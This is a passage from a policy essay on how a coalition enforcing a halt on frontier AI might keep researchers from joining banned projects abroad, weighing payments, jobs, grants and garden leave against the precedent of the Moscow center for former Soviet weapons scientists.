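A wealthy non-member state would have a big advantage in such a contest because it could choose whom to pay. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund reported assets of about $900 billion at the end of 2024. A fund of that size could offer 50 researchers $100 million each for $5 billion, less than 1 percent of its assets. If a coalition did not know which 50 would get the offer, it would have to pay all 5,000 researchers the same amount to match it, at a cost of $500 billion. It could instead pay only the 150 most valuable people, for $15 billion, but it would have to guess who they were.

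Two years would also be too short, because know-how might stay valuable for a decade or more during a halt. Ten years at $1.5 million each would cost $75 billion. The American government planned to stop funding the Moscow center by 2003, but the center is still running.

### Jobs, grants and paid leave

Jobs in the joint project would attract the most ambitious researchers, because only the project could lawfully do frontier work. These jobs would cost little extra, since the project needs staff anyway. But the project could not hire everyone, and its security checks would exclude some people and delay others.

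Research on AI safety, or on uses such as medicine, could employ many of the rest, and the work could still be interesting. According to Scher and colleagues, the MIRI draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10^22 operations without permission, and with up to 10^24 under monitoring. The upper limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, which is enough for serious experiments.

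Someone would have to check that the research was as harmless as it sounded. American reviewers at the Moscow center rejected a proposed rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. Reviewers of AI research would face harder cases, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a frontier model.

A funder would also have to decide whether to keep teams together. Letting thirty colleagues move to a hospital project as a group makes the job more attractive, but they could restart frontier work quickly if the agreement failed. Grants that individuals could take to any approved employer would probably disperse the teams over time without forcing anyone to leave their team.

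State-paid garden leave would be the quickest option to arrange because nobody has to design or review a project. It would suit people waiting for a security clearance or a new post. Many would be miserable if it lasted a long time, as the complaints at Google DeepMind suggest. Bored researchers would also have plenty of time to talk to recruiters while on full pay.

### Who would still go

Paying researchers to stay could reward them for threatening to leave. If a government paid more to researchers who had foreign offers, others would seek them too. A flat rate, based on the job each person held before governments announced the ban, would avoid this, but most of the money would go to people who were never going to leave. Suppose again that 50 of the 5,000 would otherwise join a banned project. Even if the $15 billion program stopped all of them, it would cost $300 million for each departure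 it prevented. A government that expected a catastrophe might consider that cheap, but voters might not. In the 1990s, some Americans asked why their government was supporting Russian scientists while laboratories at home were laying people off, and AI researchers are much less sympathetic recipients.

The coalition would not have to match the highest offers to keep most researchers. Someone who took $100 million from a non-member state would have to move their family there and, under a do-not-assist law, might be arrested in any member state. Many frontier researchers are also already rich, so another few million matters less to them, whether it comes from the coalition or a non-member state.

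That wealth also makes the Moscow center an imperfect precedent. The American programs assumed that "a financially desperate weapons scientist is a proliferation risk", as *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* put it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Twenty dollars a day could remove that desperation, but not ambition or conviction. Even among Russian scientists who had received Western grants, 12 percent were willing to consider working in a hostile state.

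A researcher who badly wants to build superintelligence, or who thinks the agreement is a disastrous mistake, may refuse to work on something else for any amount of money. Refusing would not be evidence of a plan to break the law, since other people would refuse so they could teach, start a company or retire. But if someone turned down a well-paid research post and then began negotiating with a banned project, the government would have a much better case for restricting that person than the other 4,999 researchers.
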